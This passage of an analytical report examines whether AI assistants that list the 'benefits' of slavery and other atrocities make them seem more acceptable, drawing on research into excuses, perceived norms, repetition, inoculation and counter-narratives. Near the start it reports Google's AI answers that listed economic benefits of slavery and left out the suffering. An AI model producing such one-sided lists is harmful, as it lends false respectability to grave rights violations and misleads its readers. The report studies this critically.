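These searches were only for benefits, so the replies were not balanced. 3dtested's *Google's AI Bots Tout 'Benefits' of Genocide, Slavery, Fascism, Other Evils* also describes a more neutral query, "was slavery beneficial". Google's system listed benefits to the US economy and some downsides, but omitted human suffering and centuries of racism. An answer can therefore give two sides and still leave out the main objection. When Ray put similar questions to Microsoft's Bing, its answer began, "Slavery was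 not beneficial for anyone, except for the slave owners".

Assistants have changed a lot since 2023. In The Washington Post's 2026 test, only Gemini offered an argument for military conquest, but the result from one question is weak evidence of how today's assistants would answer a question about slavery.

Unlike drinking and the other habits in the previous section, which mainly harm the person who has them, slavery and genocide harm people who have no say in what a reader concludes. The reports about Google do not show whether the lists changed anyone's mind. Research on other kinds of message suggests four ways such a list could make a harmful act seem more acceptable.

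| Route | What would change | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | People who already hold the view can give a respectable reason for it | Public expression, punishment by others |
| Perceived acceptance | People think the view is more common than they had assumed | Beliefs about others, public and private donations, punishment by others |
| Familiarity | The act provokes less anger | Individual moral judgments |
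| Contrast | Milder harms look moderate beside the act | Choices between policies |

### An excuse for saying it

Some people keep quiet about an opinion because they fear what others will think of them. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Justifying Dissent* that a published argument can lead these people to speak up without changing what they believe. In their model, people voice a view if the satisfaction of doing so outweighs the social penalty, which depends on how much more prejudiced than average the audience thinks they are.

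Suppose the average person scores 2 on a scale of prejudice, and only people who score 9 are willing to call for mass deportations. Anyone who does so looks 7 points more prejudiced than average. A well-known study then links immigration to crime and persuades an equal number of people who score 3 to make the same call. The audience can't tell the two groups apart, so it guesses that each speaker scores 6, only 4 points above average. Calling for deportations now carries less stigma for everyone, including people who agreed all along but had been afraid to say so.

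To test this, the researchers had Democrats and independents read an article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that more police means less violent crime. Those who then joined a campaign against defunding the police could schedule a tweet about it. In one version, the tweet said they had seen the article before joining, which suggested that the evidence had persuaded them. In the other, it said they had seen the article after joining. Both versions were true, because everyone saw the article once before joining and once after. The researchers never posted the tweets, though participants thought they might.

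A second experiment used Republicans and independents, a campaign to deport all illegal Mexican immigrants, and a Fox News clip about crime. In two more experiments, Democrats and independents saw one of the tweets and could deny its author a $1 bonus at no cost to themselves.

| | Tweet said "after" (no excuse) | Tweet said "before" (excuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to post against defunding the police | 55% | 66% |
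| Denied the author of that tweet a bonus | 47% | 40% |
| Willing to post in favour of deportation | 47% | 64% |
| Denied the author of that tweet a bonus | 80% | 74% |

Everyone who chose whether to post had read the same article or watched the same clip, so persuasion cannot explain the differences. The wording also made no difference for tweets about saving the Amazon rainforest or abolishing daylight saving time, where few people fear a backlash. The article's effect on private opinion was small (0.12 standard deviations) and could be due to chance (p = 0.059).

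Bursztyn and colleagues show mathematically that an argument can provide an excuse even if it puts off as many people as it persuades, as long as the audience believes it persuaded some people. A bare list of pros and cons might therefore leave average opinion unchanged and still help people voice a view they had kept to themselves. An experiment that measured only private attitudes would miss this.

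But the excuse has to be believable. When the researchers removed the tweet's references to Princeton and to scientific evidence, the excuse raised people's stated willingness to post by 5 points instead of 11, though the difference could be chance. They also argue that an excuse fails if only prejudiced people would have come across it. Someone who says "I asked a chatbot for the benefits of slavery" has a poor excuse, because asking already looks suspicious. It would be a better excuse if the same points had appeared in an answer to a general question about the cotton trade's history. Either excuse would be weaker if the audience knew that a chatbot will argue for almost anything on request.

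Slavery also differs from the topics in these experiments because so few people secretly favour it. Many Democrats opposed defunding the police but worried about saying so, and an excuse could lead many of them to speak openly. An excuse is more dangerous when many people privately support the harm, such as mistreating an unpopular minority.

### A changed sense of what others accept

People may also speak more freely if they think others agree with them. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested this with 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh area. The researchers told half the participants that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. They then offered everyone a small cash reward for authorizing a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organization.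 Half expected their decision to be anonymous, and the other half expected other participants from the area to see it.

| | Told that Clinton won | Told that Trump won |
|---|---|---|
| Donated when the decision was private | 30% | 31% |
| Donated when the decision was public | 20% | 33% |

Among people who heard that Clinton had won, fewer donated in public than in private, which suggests they thought the donation would look bad. Among people who heard that Trump had won, this difference disappeared. This group also estimated that more local voters would agree with an anti-immigrant statement (50.1 percent, compared with 42.6 percent).

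News of Trump's win hardly changed private donations, so it did not seem to make people more hostile to immigrants. By a rough calculation, though, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 7, so a modest change in private views is still possible. The pattern matches Tankard and Paluck's surveys on the same-sex marriage ruling.

Bursztyn and colleagues then asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave significantly more to a person who had donated in public in an area that Trump won, and so might have been trying to fit in. When the donation was private, the election result made no difference. As in the experiments on excuses, observers were more lenient when they could think of a motive other than prejudice.

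Unlike an election result, a list of arguments doesn't show how many people support each side. Readers might still take it as a rough sign of how opinion divides, as people did with the comments from economists in Koehler's experiments. Phrases such as "some say" encourage this, because readers learn that the view has supporters but not how many. Google's answer used this phrase for the claim that slavery was benevolent. Readers would have had less reason to think the view had become respectable if the answer had included a note that almost nobody holds it today.

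In both sets of experiments, what people would do in public changed more than what they privately believed. This is still serious, because people who hear a view more often may come to share it, and people who want to harm others can find allies more easily when they can speak openly. Neither set followed people long enough to test this.

### Getting used to the act

People seem to judge a wrong slightly less harshly after reading about it more than once, even if nobody defends it. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 people rated misdeeds as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read a description of them. Repeated reading also weakened people's emotional reactions, and the effect disappeared when Effron told them to judge by reason rather than emotion.

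Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested the effect in everyday life. For 15 days, they texted 607 Americans headlines about corporate misconduct, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical the conduct was, from 0 to 100, in headlines they had received and in new ones. The repeated misdeeds averaged 79.4 and the new ones 80.9, a difference about half as large as in earlier laboratory experiments.

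Each further repetition had a smaller effect. Unethicality ratings fell by 0.8 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of times a person had seen the headline, so the second viewing lowered the rating by about 0.55 points and the sixteenth by only 0.05. By this formula, an adult who has already come across slavery a hundred times in books, films and lessons would lower their rating by less than 0.01 points after reading about it once more. The effect should be larger for harms that a person has rarely heard of.

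Repeated reports of a misdeed can also suggest how others see it. *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025) describes five experiments in which 3,939 people saw the same misdeed in reports from several sources. In most of the experiments that measured the overall effect, repetition made people more lenient, even though wide coverage could make a misdeed seem notorious and lead people to judge it more harshly. In the last experiment, each repeated misdeed came with news that it had drawn more than a million negative reactions. People still felt less strongly about these misdeeds than about new ones, but they no longer judged them more leniently.

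The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* describes an experiment on whether people hide their growing leniency from others. The researchers asked some of the 807 participants to imagine that their ratings would appear on social media. Repetition lowered these participants' ratings by 3.9 points, compared with 2.3 points for participants whose ratings were confidential. The researchers had predicted the opposite pattern, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

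These studies tested descriptions of acts rather than arguments about them, so the loss of anger they found could follow from any answer that mentions the act, including one that condemns it. They give little reason to think that a list of benefits is worse than a list of drawbacks. Still, a user who asks about the same act many times might become slightly less disturbed by it, whatever the assistant says.

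### Making milder harms look moderate

Political activists sometimes promote an extreme policy in the hope that a milder one will look reasonable beside it. People often call this shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. Six survey experiments in the United States support the idea. When the options included an extreme proposal, people saw the moderate proposal on the same side as closer to the centre and became more likely to prefer it. There was no sign that their own positions on the issues changed.

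Suppose an assistant says that people disagree over whether shoplifters should get a fine, a short prison sentence or ten years in prison. If it adds that some people favour cutting off thieves' hands, ten years is no longer the harshest option. A reader could find amputation appalling and still start to see ten years in prison as a compromise.

The survey experiments covered ordinary political disputes and measured people's stated preferences, not what they would say in front of others or how they would treat someone who disagreed. A list of pros and cons usually deals with one act, so contrast between options matters more when a user asks for a range of options or opinions. This contrast can only affect readers who could accept one of the milder options. Someone who opposes all forced expulsions has no reason to support a small one just because the assistant also mentioned a large one.

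### Whether giving a view a platform is evidence for it

The philosopher Neil Levy makes a different argument about legitimation. In *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019), he says that an invitation to speak is itself a reason to take the speaker's view more seriously. The invitation is higher-order evidence, which bears on whether a claim deserves belief but does not come from the subject of the claim. For example, a graph of infection rates is ordinary evidence about a virus, while a respected university's decision to invite someone to deny that the virus is dangerous is higher-order evidence, because universities usually invite people who know what they are talking about.

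Levy objects that the usual response to a bad speech, answering it with a better one, can refute everything the speaker says but not the fact that the university thought the speaker worth hearing. The audience may forget the details of the debate but remember that it took place. *Justifying Cancel Culture*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, makes a similar point about a Covid denier who speaks at an institution of learning and gains from its reputation.

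Levy accepts that free speech is valuable and that suppressing it has costs. He concludes only that refusing a platform is sometimes justified when there is good reason to think the speaker is wrong, which leaves open who decides that. *Not up for debate* (2026) considers whether an issue is "epistemically settled", meaning that evidence and sound arguments support only one side, and treats reasons for and against a platform as ones that stronger reasons can override. Levy thinks people can defend no-platforming without being paternalistic, but *Rescuing Liberalism from Silencing* raises the more basic objection that his view is in strong tension with liberal principles.

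Even if Levy is right about universities, the argument may not apply to AI assistants, because an invitation is evidence only if the host is selective. Suppose someone thinks an unfamiliar view has a 10 percent chance of being defensible. The table uses invented figures to show what that estimate should be after they learn that a host has presented the view.

| Host | Share of defensible views it presents | Share of indefensible views it presents | Chance that this view is defensible |
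|---|---|---|---|
| Selective university | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| Assistant that answers nearly everything | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| Assistant that refuses many bad requests | 95% | 30% | 26% |

As with the two equal columns, users can be misled if they don't know how selective an assistant is, and may treat its answer as they would an invitation from a university. The last row also implies that the more indefensible views an assistant refuses to present, the more respectable the remaining ones look, which is awkward for developers.

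Gizmodo found that in 2023 Google's search gave no AI answer to searches containing "abortion" or "Trump indictment" but did answer "benefits of slavery". Nobody at Google seems to have planned for the slavery query, but a user who noticed the difference could reasonably have concluded that Google considered the benefits of slavery a safer subject than abortion.

A chatbot's reply also differs from a lecture in that no speaker gains a reputation from it and usually only one person reads it. The user chose the question, while a university chooses its speakers. Levy's argument therefore applies more strongly when an assistant brings up a defence of a harmful act unprompted, because the user may assume that it had a reason to.

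### Why anyone should hear the case

The best-known argument for letting people hear such views comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which gives several reasons not to silence an opinion. The opinion may be true, or mostly false but with some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to defend the truth against it will hold the truth as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it. Mill also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who sincerely believe them, because teachers who disagree tend to present them weakly.

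On this view, a student who knows that slavery was wrong should also be able to explain what was wrong with its defenders' arguments. Many of those defenders were educated people who claimed that slavery was good for the enslaved. Students who never read such claims may not recognize similar ones when someone uses them to justify forced labour today.

Mill thought that an audience understands the truth better after a bad argument loses, but Levy thinks it may also be left with the misleading impression that the losing side deserved to take part in the debate. Both can be right, and which effect is larger probably depends on the audience and the setting. Mill himself thought setting mattered. He would have let newspapers print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but he accepted that the state could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

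A bare list does not do all that Mill wanted, because it mentions the case for slavery without giving it in full or in the words of anyone who believed it, and it leaves the reader to work out the reply. A user who wanted to understand the pro-slavery argument would learn more from an advocate's speech, with an explanation of who the speaker was and what he or she stood to gain.

Historians also discuss the benefits of atrocities because they have to explain why people committed them. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning studied a battalion of German reserve policemen who shot Jewish civilians in occupied Poland. Most were middle-aged men, not selected for fanaticism, and their commander had offered to excuse some of them from the first massacre. Browning considered motives such as conformity and career ambition, and insisted that explaining the killers' behaviour did not excuse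 it. A history that left out what perpetrators wanted would make atrocities look like the work of monsters and do little to help readers recognize the early stages of another atrocity.

### Who gained, and whether the gain counts

Historians can describe what perpetrators gained without suggesting that the gain counts in favour of the crime. Evidence can support or refute the historical claim that slave owners made large profits, but the claim that those profits are an argument for slavery is a moral one. Listing the profits under "benefits" or "pros" turns the historical claim into the moral one without justification.

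Moral theories differ on whether a wrongdoer's gain counts at all. A strict utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on everyone's well-being, would count the owner's profit as a good and say that the suffering vastly outweighed it. Others hold that nobody is entitled to weigh profits made by violating people's rights against those violations. Including the profit in a list of pros and cons is closer to the utilitarian view, because it makes the profit one consideration among others. But even a utilitarian would reject a list that leaves out the suffering, as Google's answer did.

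The entries in Google's list look different when each one says who gained and at whose expense.

| Entry in the list of benefits | The same point as a statement of who gained |
|---|---|
| "Fueling the plantation economy" | Plantation owners profited from work they did not pay for |
| "Being a large capital asset" | Owners could sell the people they held, or borrow money against them |
| "Slaves developed specialized trades" | Some enslaved people learned trades, and their owners usually took most of what they earned |

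The third entry is the most misleading because it presents the victims as the ones who benefited. It also implicitly compares them with people who learned nothing, when they should be compared with people who were free to learn a trade and keep their wages.

The right-hand column contains at least as much information as the left, so an assistant that used it would not have to withhold anything from a student writing about the economics of slavery. The columns would be equally useful to a historian, but only the left one gives ready-made arguments to someone looking for an excuse. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by showing each column to half of a group of readers. They would need to ask what readers think of slavery, how many other people they think would defend it, and how harshly they would judge someone who repeated the list in public.

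## Does hearing a harmful argument with its rebuttal build resistance?

Mill thought that people who never hear a true belief challenged forget the reasons for it. In the 1950s, psychologists began testing a related idea, that people resist an opposing argument better if they have already heard it before someone makes it in earnest. O'Keefe found a small advantage for messages that rebut objections, but only in what people think right after reading. To measure resistance, researchers have to show people a second message later that argues the other way.

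Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published an early test in 1953. Students heard a radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version gave only supporting arguments, and the other also raised opposing ones. The two versions changed opinions by similar amounts. A week later, some of the students heard a programme that argued the opposite. Among them, the effect of the one-sided version almost disappeared, but most of the effect of the two-sided version remained.

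### A weakened argument and its rebuttal

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire developed this finding into inoculation theory. He proposed that hearing a weakened argument with its rebuttal could prepare people for a stronger argument, just as a vaccine containing a weakened virus prepares the body to fight off the real one. *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization* (Braddock, 2018) illustrates the method with malt liquor, a cheap, strong beer. The last row of the table adds an invented attack.

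| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Existing belief | Malt liquor is bad for me. |
| Warning | One day, someone might try to convince you that it is good. |
| Weakened argument | It might even seem good. |
| Rebuttal | It tastes awful, and the alcohol damages your liver. |
| Later attack | A friend praises it and offers you a bottle. |

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the theory in 1961 on beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. They reasoned that people are overconfident about such beliefs and have no practice in defending them. Some participants prepared with arguments that supported the belief, while others prepared with arguments against it followed by rebuttals. All later read an attack on the belief. The supportive arguments gave little protection against the attack, but the rebutted arguments gave a good deal.

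McGuire proposed that people who have never heard a belief challenged ignore arguments in its favour because they find them too obvious. A mild challenge shows them that the belief needs defending, and the rebuttal gives them a way to defend it. He also warned that the challenge must not be strong enough to change their minds by itself.

Most people firmly believe that slavery and torture are wrong and rarely have to argue for it, as with the belief about brushing teeth. The theory should therefore apply better to beliefs about harmful acts than to beliefs about gun control, where most people have already heard the other side.

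### How strong the protection is and how long it lasts

In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the research on inoculation in a meta-analysis. *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* (Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) gives the average effect they found as 0.43 standard deviations across 41 experiments. If people rated a proposal from −3 to +3, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, inoculated people would end up about two-thirds of a point closer to their original belief after hearing an argument against it than people who had not been prepared. Inoculation also protected people better than hearing arguments that supported their belief.

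Rebutting one argument in advance protected people about as well against unrebutted arguments as against that one. An assistant might therefore build some resistance by rebutting two or three arguments for a harmful act, without predicting every argument an advocate could use.

Banas and Rains did not find that people resisted more when the treatment made them feel more threatened. McGuire expected threat to motivate people to defend their beliefs, so this result counts against part of his explanation. It also suggests the rebuttal may matter more than the warning.

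The protection was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately after the treatment, but it declined after two weeks. In more recent research on misinformation, the duration varies. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* reports experiments where the effect of a written inoculation had weakened after about 30 days but was still detectable. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* (Lewandowsky and Yesilada, 2021) cites a study of a 15-minute game whose benefits wore off within two months, but lasted three months when players were tested repeatedly. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025) also concludes that a single inoculation is not enough. A user who reads one good rebuttal from an assistant may have forgotten it by the time they hear an advocate make the harmful argument.

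### More discerning or only more suspicious

Much of the recent research aims to protect people from false news. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* distinguishes two approaches. Issue-based inoculation rebuts a particular false claim, as McGuire rebutted particular arguments. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize methods that many false claims share, such as emotional manipulation and faulty logic.

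Teaching people to spot tricks could make them distrust everything. Suppose someone reads ten true headlines and ten false ones, and rejects six of the false ones and two of the true ones. After playing an inoculation game, the player rejects eight of the false ones. If the player still rejects only two true ones, the game has improved discrimination, the ability to tell true from false. If the player now rejects four true ones, the number of correct answers is unchanged and the player has only become more suspicious. In a study that used only false headlines, both results would look like success.

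Researchers disagree about whether this training more often improves discrimination, the ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, or only makes people more suspicious of both. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of games such as Bad News, in which players learn the tricks of fake news by using them, and found more suspicion without better discrimination. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which used far fewer studies.

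The larger reanalysis is the better guide to the average effect, though one of its authors, Sander van der Linden, helped to develop Bad News and has an interest in the result. Individual studies can still find no benefit. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested the game on people in India, where an earlier study had found that players became better at telling true headlines from false ones. It varied which headlines people rated before and after playing, so that differences between the headlines could not be mistaken for an effect of the game. Overall, players became neither more discerning nor more suspicious.

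Another meta-analysis, from 2023, is widely cited but a weaker guide. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. In *Correction*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that they had wrongly described their meta-analysis as using only randomized trials, but reported that removing the exception made little difference.

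Belief in conspiracy theories seems harder to shift. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pools 56 samples with 27,996 people and finds an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations, with large differences between studies. That average includes fact-checks and other interventions as well as inoculation.

People may also fail to use what they have learned. Inoculated people are better at recognizing a manipulation technique when researchers ask them directly whether a post is manipulative. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether inoculated people also notice emotional manipulation unprompted while scrolling, and found a limited effect (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*).

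### A briefing made with AI

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a language model to identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims, in 51 languages, that professional fact-checkers had examined. The strategies included borrowed authority, appeals to fear and hints of a conspiracy. From these, the researchers wrote the lesson, a briefing on the most common strategies and how they combine.

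Researchers assigned 749 Americans to one of five groups. The full briefing explained persuasive strategies, gave people three claims to practise on, and reminded them that a claim can use these strategies and still be true. Other groups received only part of this briefing, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. Everyone then rated how believable they found seven true claims and 13 false ones written by AI.

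People who got the full briefing rated true and false claims 0.23 points further apart on a 7-point scale than people who got no briefing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On unfamiliar topics, the gap was 0.42 points wider, with a 95 percent range from 0.03 to 0.80. On familiar topics, the briefing made almost no difference. Belief in true claims was nearly identical in all five groups, so there was no sign that the briefing made people cynical.

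The reminder seems to have mattered when Guo and colleagues gave the same material to AI models instead of people. Gemini 2.5 Flash got better at separating true from false claims when the briefing included the reminder, but got worse without it because it rated true claims as less believable. People did not show this problem with either version of the briefing.

In this trial, AI helped prepare a briefing, but participants did not discuss it with a chatbot. The briefing taught general techniques and did not rebut any particular argument. An assistant answering a question about a harmful act could rebut the specific arguments it lists, which is closer to McGuire's method.

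### Tests on extremist persuasion

The most relevant tests involving harmful acts use extremist propaganda. In a June 2018 survey by Braddock, 357 people read propaganda from either a left-wing or a right-wing extremist group. Most first read an inoculation message from a researcher or a former extremist. It warned them that the group would try to persuade them and rebutted specific claims the group would make.

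Inoculated people mentally argued back more than people with no inoculation and found the group less credible (46.8 compared with 56.5). They also reported less intention to support the group (35.4 compared with 45.0, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations). Neither the source of the inoculation message nor the kind of propaganda that followed it made a detectable difference.

The published version of the study, *Vaccinating Against Hate* (Braddock, 2019), links the lower support to inoculated people finding the group less credible and feeling more reactance, which is resentment at an attempt to influence them. Inoculation had no separate link to people's intention to support the group after accounting for both changes. But Braddock randomly assigned only the inoculation, so the study is weaker evidence that these changes lowered support than that inoculation did.

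Saleh and colleagues used a game, Radicalise, to teach people how extremists recruit. Players become the chief recruitment officer of an invented group that wants to blow up the polar ice caps with nuclear weapons. They look for a vulnerable person on social media, gain the person's trust, isolate them from friends and family, and push them toward a crime. Of the 291 British participants, 135 played Radicalise and the others played Tetris. The Radicalise players became better at spotting manipulative messages and at recognizing what makes someone vulnerable to recruitment.

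The game's cause, destroying the ice caps, is so absurd that hardly anyone will be won over to it, so players can learn a recruiter's methods without hearing a persuasive case for violence. But the experiment tested whether people could recognize those methods, and someone who recognizes them can still find the recruiter's cause attractive.

Lewandowsky and Yesilada tested whether one lesson could protect people against opposed kinds of extremism. They showed 591 British adults one of two five-minute videos. Half watched a video explaining hasty generalization, emotional manipulation and the exaggeration of conflict between groups, using examples unrelated to Islam. The others watched a video about bitcoin and the history of money. Each participant then watched either an Islamophobic or a radical-Islamist video.

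| Average rating of the extremist video | After the inoculation video | After the unrelated video |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (1 to 5) | 1.95 | 2.30 |
| Agreement (1 to 6) | 2.67 | 2.92 |
| Likelihood of sharing it (1 to 5) | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Support for its ideas (0 to 100) | 21.5 | 25.6 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the fourth narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). The lesson worked about equally well against both kinds of video. But nobody watched a reliable video about Islam, so the experiment cannot show whether people became more discerning or would have judged anything they saw next more harshly.

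The participants also chose what to watch next from five titles that ranged from harmless to extreme. The inoculation made no difference to their choices, which were the closest any of these three studies came to measuring behaviour. Lewandowsky and Yesilada suggest that viewers may not have noticed that some titles were more extreme than others. The studies otherwise measured opinions, intentions and recognition of techniques, mostly within minutes of the lesson, so it is unknown whether inoculation keeps anyone from joining a violent group.

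### When counter-narratives backfire

Inoculation theory assumes that people already hold the belief being protected. Governments often want to reach people who might not hold it, and many have used counter-narratives, messages meant to discredit an extremist group. In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020) tested nine of them on 886 American Muslims. They attributed each text to the US government, an imam or a defector from Islamic State (ISIS). A social text described the suffering of civilians, a political one described the group's members as power-hungry liars, and a religious one quoted a verse of the Quran against killing.

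On average, the texts slightly reduced support for ISIS compared with an unrelated text about political systems. The political text from a defector worked best, lowering support by 0.79 points on a 7-point scale. But five of the nine texts seemed to backfire among people with a high need for closure, meaning a strong desire for clear and certain answers. Earlier research had linked this trait to extremist views. Those five texts included all three religious ones and none of the political ones.

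Bélanger and colleagues conclude that counter-narratives can drive the people most at risk toward extremism, and that governments should avoid them. Their evidence is weaker than that advice suggests. They measured need for closure with two statements, one about liking order in daily life and one about disliking unpredictability. Many people who agree with both are at no risk of joining a terrorist group.

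The five results also depend on the same comparison group of roughly 90 people, who read an unrelated text. In that group, people with a higher need for closure supported ISIS slightly less, which could be a coincidence. Among readers of the other five texts, they supported ISIS more, though this pattern was not always statistically significant on its own. The reported backfire is the difference between the two patterns, so if the comparison group's pattern was a coincidence, it exaggerated the backfire in every test. The researchers also did not report a direct test of whether, among people with a high need for closure, those who read a counter-narrative supported ISIS more than those who read the unrelated text.

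Even if the texts did backfire, they were not inoculations, because they condemned the group without presenting and answering its arguments, and nobody tried to persuade the readers afterwards. The political text came closest because it warned that the group lies and takes advantage of people's loneliness and insecurity. That may help explain why it worked best, although Bélanger and colleagues suggest that readers became disillusioned when they learned that the group exploits its followers.

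Reactance seems to help in Braddock's study but do harm in this one, perhaps because people resent different targets. Braddock warned participants that extremists would try to influence them, so they could resent the extremists. Someone who already sympathizes with ISIS may instead resent whoever wrote the counter-narrative. An assistant that lectures a sympathetic user could provoke the same resentment, but this experiment did not involve a chatbot or a conversation.

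### Correcting a claim after people have found reasons for it

A user may read an assistant's list of benefits and come across a rebuttal only later. In *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis, Chan and colleagues examined how well corrections work after people have heard a false claim. They pooled 52 samples with 6,878 people, mostly from experiments in which researchers supplied the false information.

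The false information had very large effects, between 2.4 and 3.1 standard deviations. The corrections also had large effects, between 1.1 and 1.3, but the original claim still influenced people who had read a correction, by 0.75 to 1.1 standard deviations. Corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons for believing the false claim.

Suppose a student reads that torture makes suspects reveal their secrets, then writes an essay explaining why it would. The student might reason that pain wears people down and that nobody would die for a minor secret. A later correction that torture produces unreliable information does not remove those reasons, and the student may keep believing the claim because of them.

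This finding applies most directly when a user goes on to develop the list's arguments, because someone who only reads a list has not produced any reasons. An assistant could encourage the user to think of reasons in favour by asking "Why might people have supported this?", or to think of rebuttals by asking "How would you answer this argument?" The APA calls thinking of rebuttals active inoculation, and *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* suggests that campaigns against extremism could use it.

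### Whether the drawbacks can serve as the rebuttal

A bare list of arguments for a harmful act normally includes no rebuttals and no warning that anyone will use those arguments to persuade the reader. Lewandowsky and Yesilada define inoculation as requiring both. Because Banas and Rains did not find that a greater sense of threat increases resistance, the missing rebuttals probably matter more than the missing warning.

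Some drawbacks in a bare list of pros and cons rebut a claimed benefit, but a drawback can also outweigh a benefit without rebutting it.

| Claimed benefit | Drawback that leaves it unanswered | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Torture makes suspects talk. | It causes terrible suffering. | Suspects say whatever they think will stop the pain, so what they say is unreliable. |
| Bribes get permits approved faster. | Honest companies lose business. | Officials who expect bribes have a reason to delay permits until someone pays. |

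Suppose an advocate later argues that torturing one prisoner could reveal where a bomb is hidden. A reader who has seen only the drawback can object that torture is cruel, but the advocate can agree and reply that letting the bomb go off would be crueller. A reader who has also seen the rebuttal can question whether the prisoner's answer would lead anyone to the bomb.

For a reader who already opposes torture, its cruelty is a supporting argument. McGuire and Papageorgis found that supporting arguments alone gave little protection against later persuasion. The bare list adds opposing arguments without rebutting them, so these results give little reason to expect it to protect anyone.

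A drawback can also be a rebuttal. An assistant could list "produces unreliable information" as a drawback of torture, which would also answer the claim that torture makes suspects talk. In Braddock's malt liquor example, the awful taste answers the claim that the drink is good, while the liver damage is closer to a drawback. A list of benefits and drawbacks might therefore inoculate readers by accident, if the drawbacks answer the benefits and readers make the connection.

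Readers may also supply the rebuttals themselves. Someone who finds an argument for torture disturbing might work out what is wrong with it and be better prepared next time. This is the strongest reason to think a list without rebuttals could build resistance, and McGuire thought a mild challenge would have a similar effect. Readers are less likely to manage this when the argument is strong or they know little about the subject. McGuire wanted a weakened argument, but a user who asks an assistant for the best case for something may get a strong one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot seemed to argue the opposing view better than participants did.

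Nobody seems to have shown people a bare list of pros and cons about a harmful act and then exposed them to a persuasive defence of it. Any protection the list gave would benefit only readers who later met such a defence, while any immediate harm could affect every reader. An earlier estimate was that a bare list might leave readers 0.05 points less opposed to a widely condemned act than a condemnation would, on a scale from −3 to +3, which adds up to 50 points across 1,000 readers. If a persuasive defence would move an unprepared reader by half a point, and having read the list would halve that shift, the list would prevent a quarter-point shift in each reader who met the defence. For this protection to offset the harm, 200 of the 1,000 readers would have to meet such a defence.

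## How do refusals, warnings and weighted answers compare?

Whether a bare list of pros and cons does harm depends on what the assistant would have written instead. Condemning a harmful act may leave readers slightly more opposed to it than a list would, but it can also annoy them. A refusal may lead them to look elsewhere. Developers have published rules about which kind of answer their models should give. Researchers have asked thousands of people which kind they like, but have much less evidence on how each kind changes attitudes.

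### What developers ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest version on 29 October 2026. That version groups the rules under five values, including minimizing harm and supporting people's ability to decide for themselves. Objectivity is still a strong default, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not guess which one a user would prefer, because guessing would risk sycophancy.

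Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI (2025) distinguished three relevant kinds of question in the October 2025 version.

| Kind of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | "Is the Earth flat?" | Emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support |
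| Contested moral question | "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance |
| Fundamental human rights violation | "Should slavery be legal?" | State clearly that it is wrong |

A bare list of the pros and cons of slavery would break the third rule. But the same document allows users to ask for one side of an argument. In one example, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and the approved reply gives one after a statement that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. The wording of a question can therefore determine whether the user gets a judgment or a list of benefits with a disclaimer.

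Under the 2025 version, models should also give each view attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. If most parents in a country approve of a practice that nearly every study finds harmful, the view that supports it deserves a lot of space based on acceptance but very little based on evidence.

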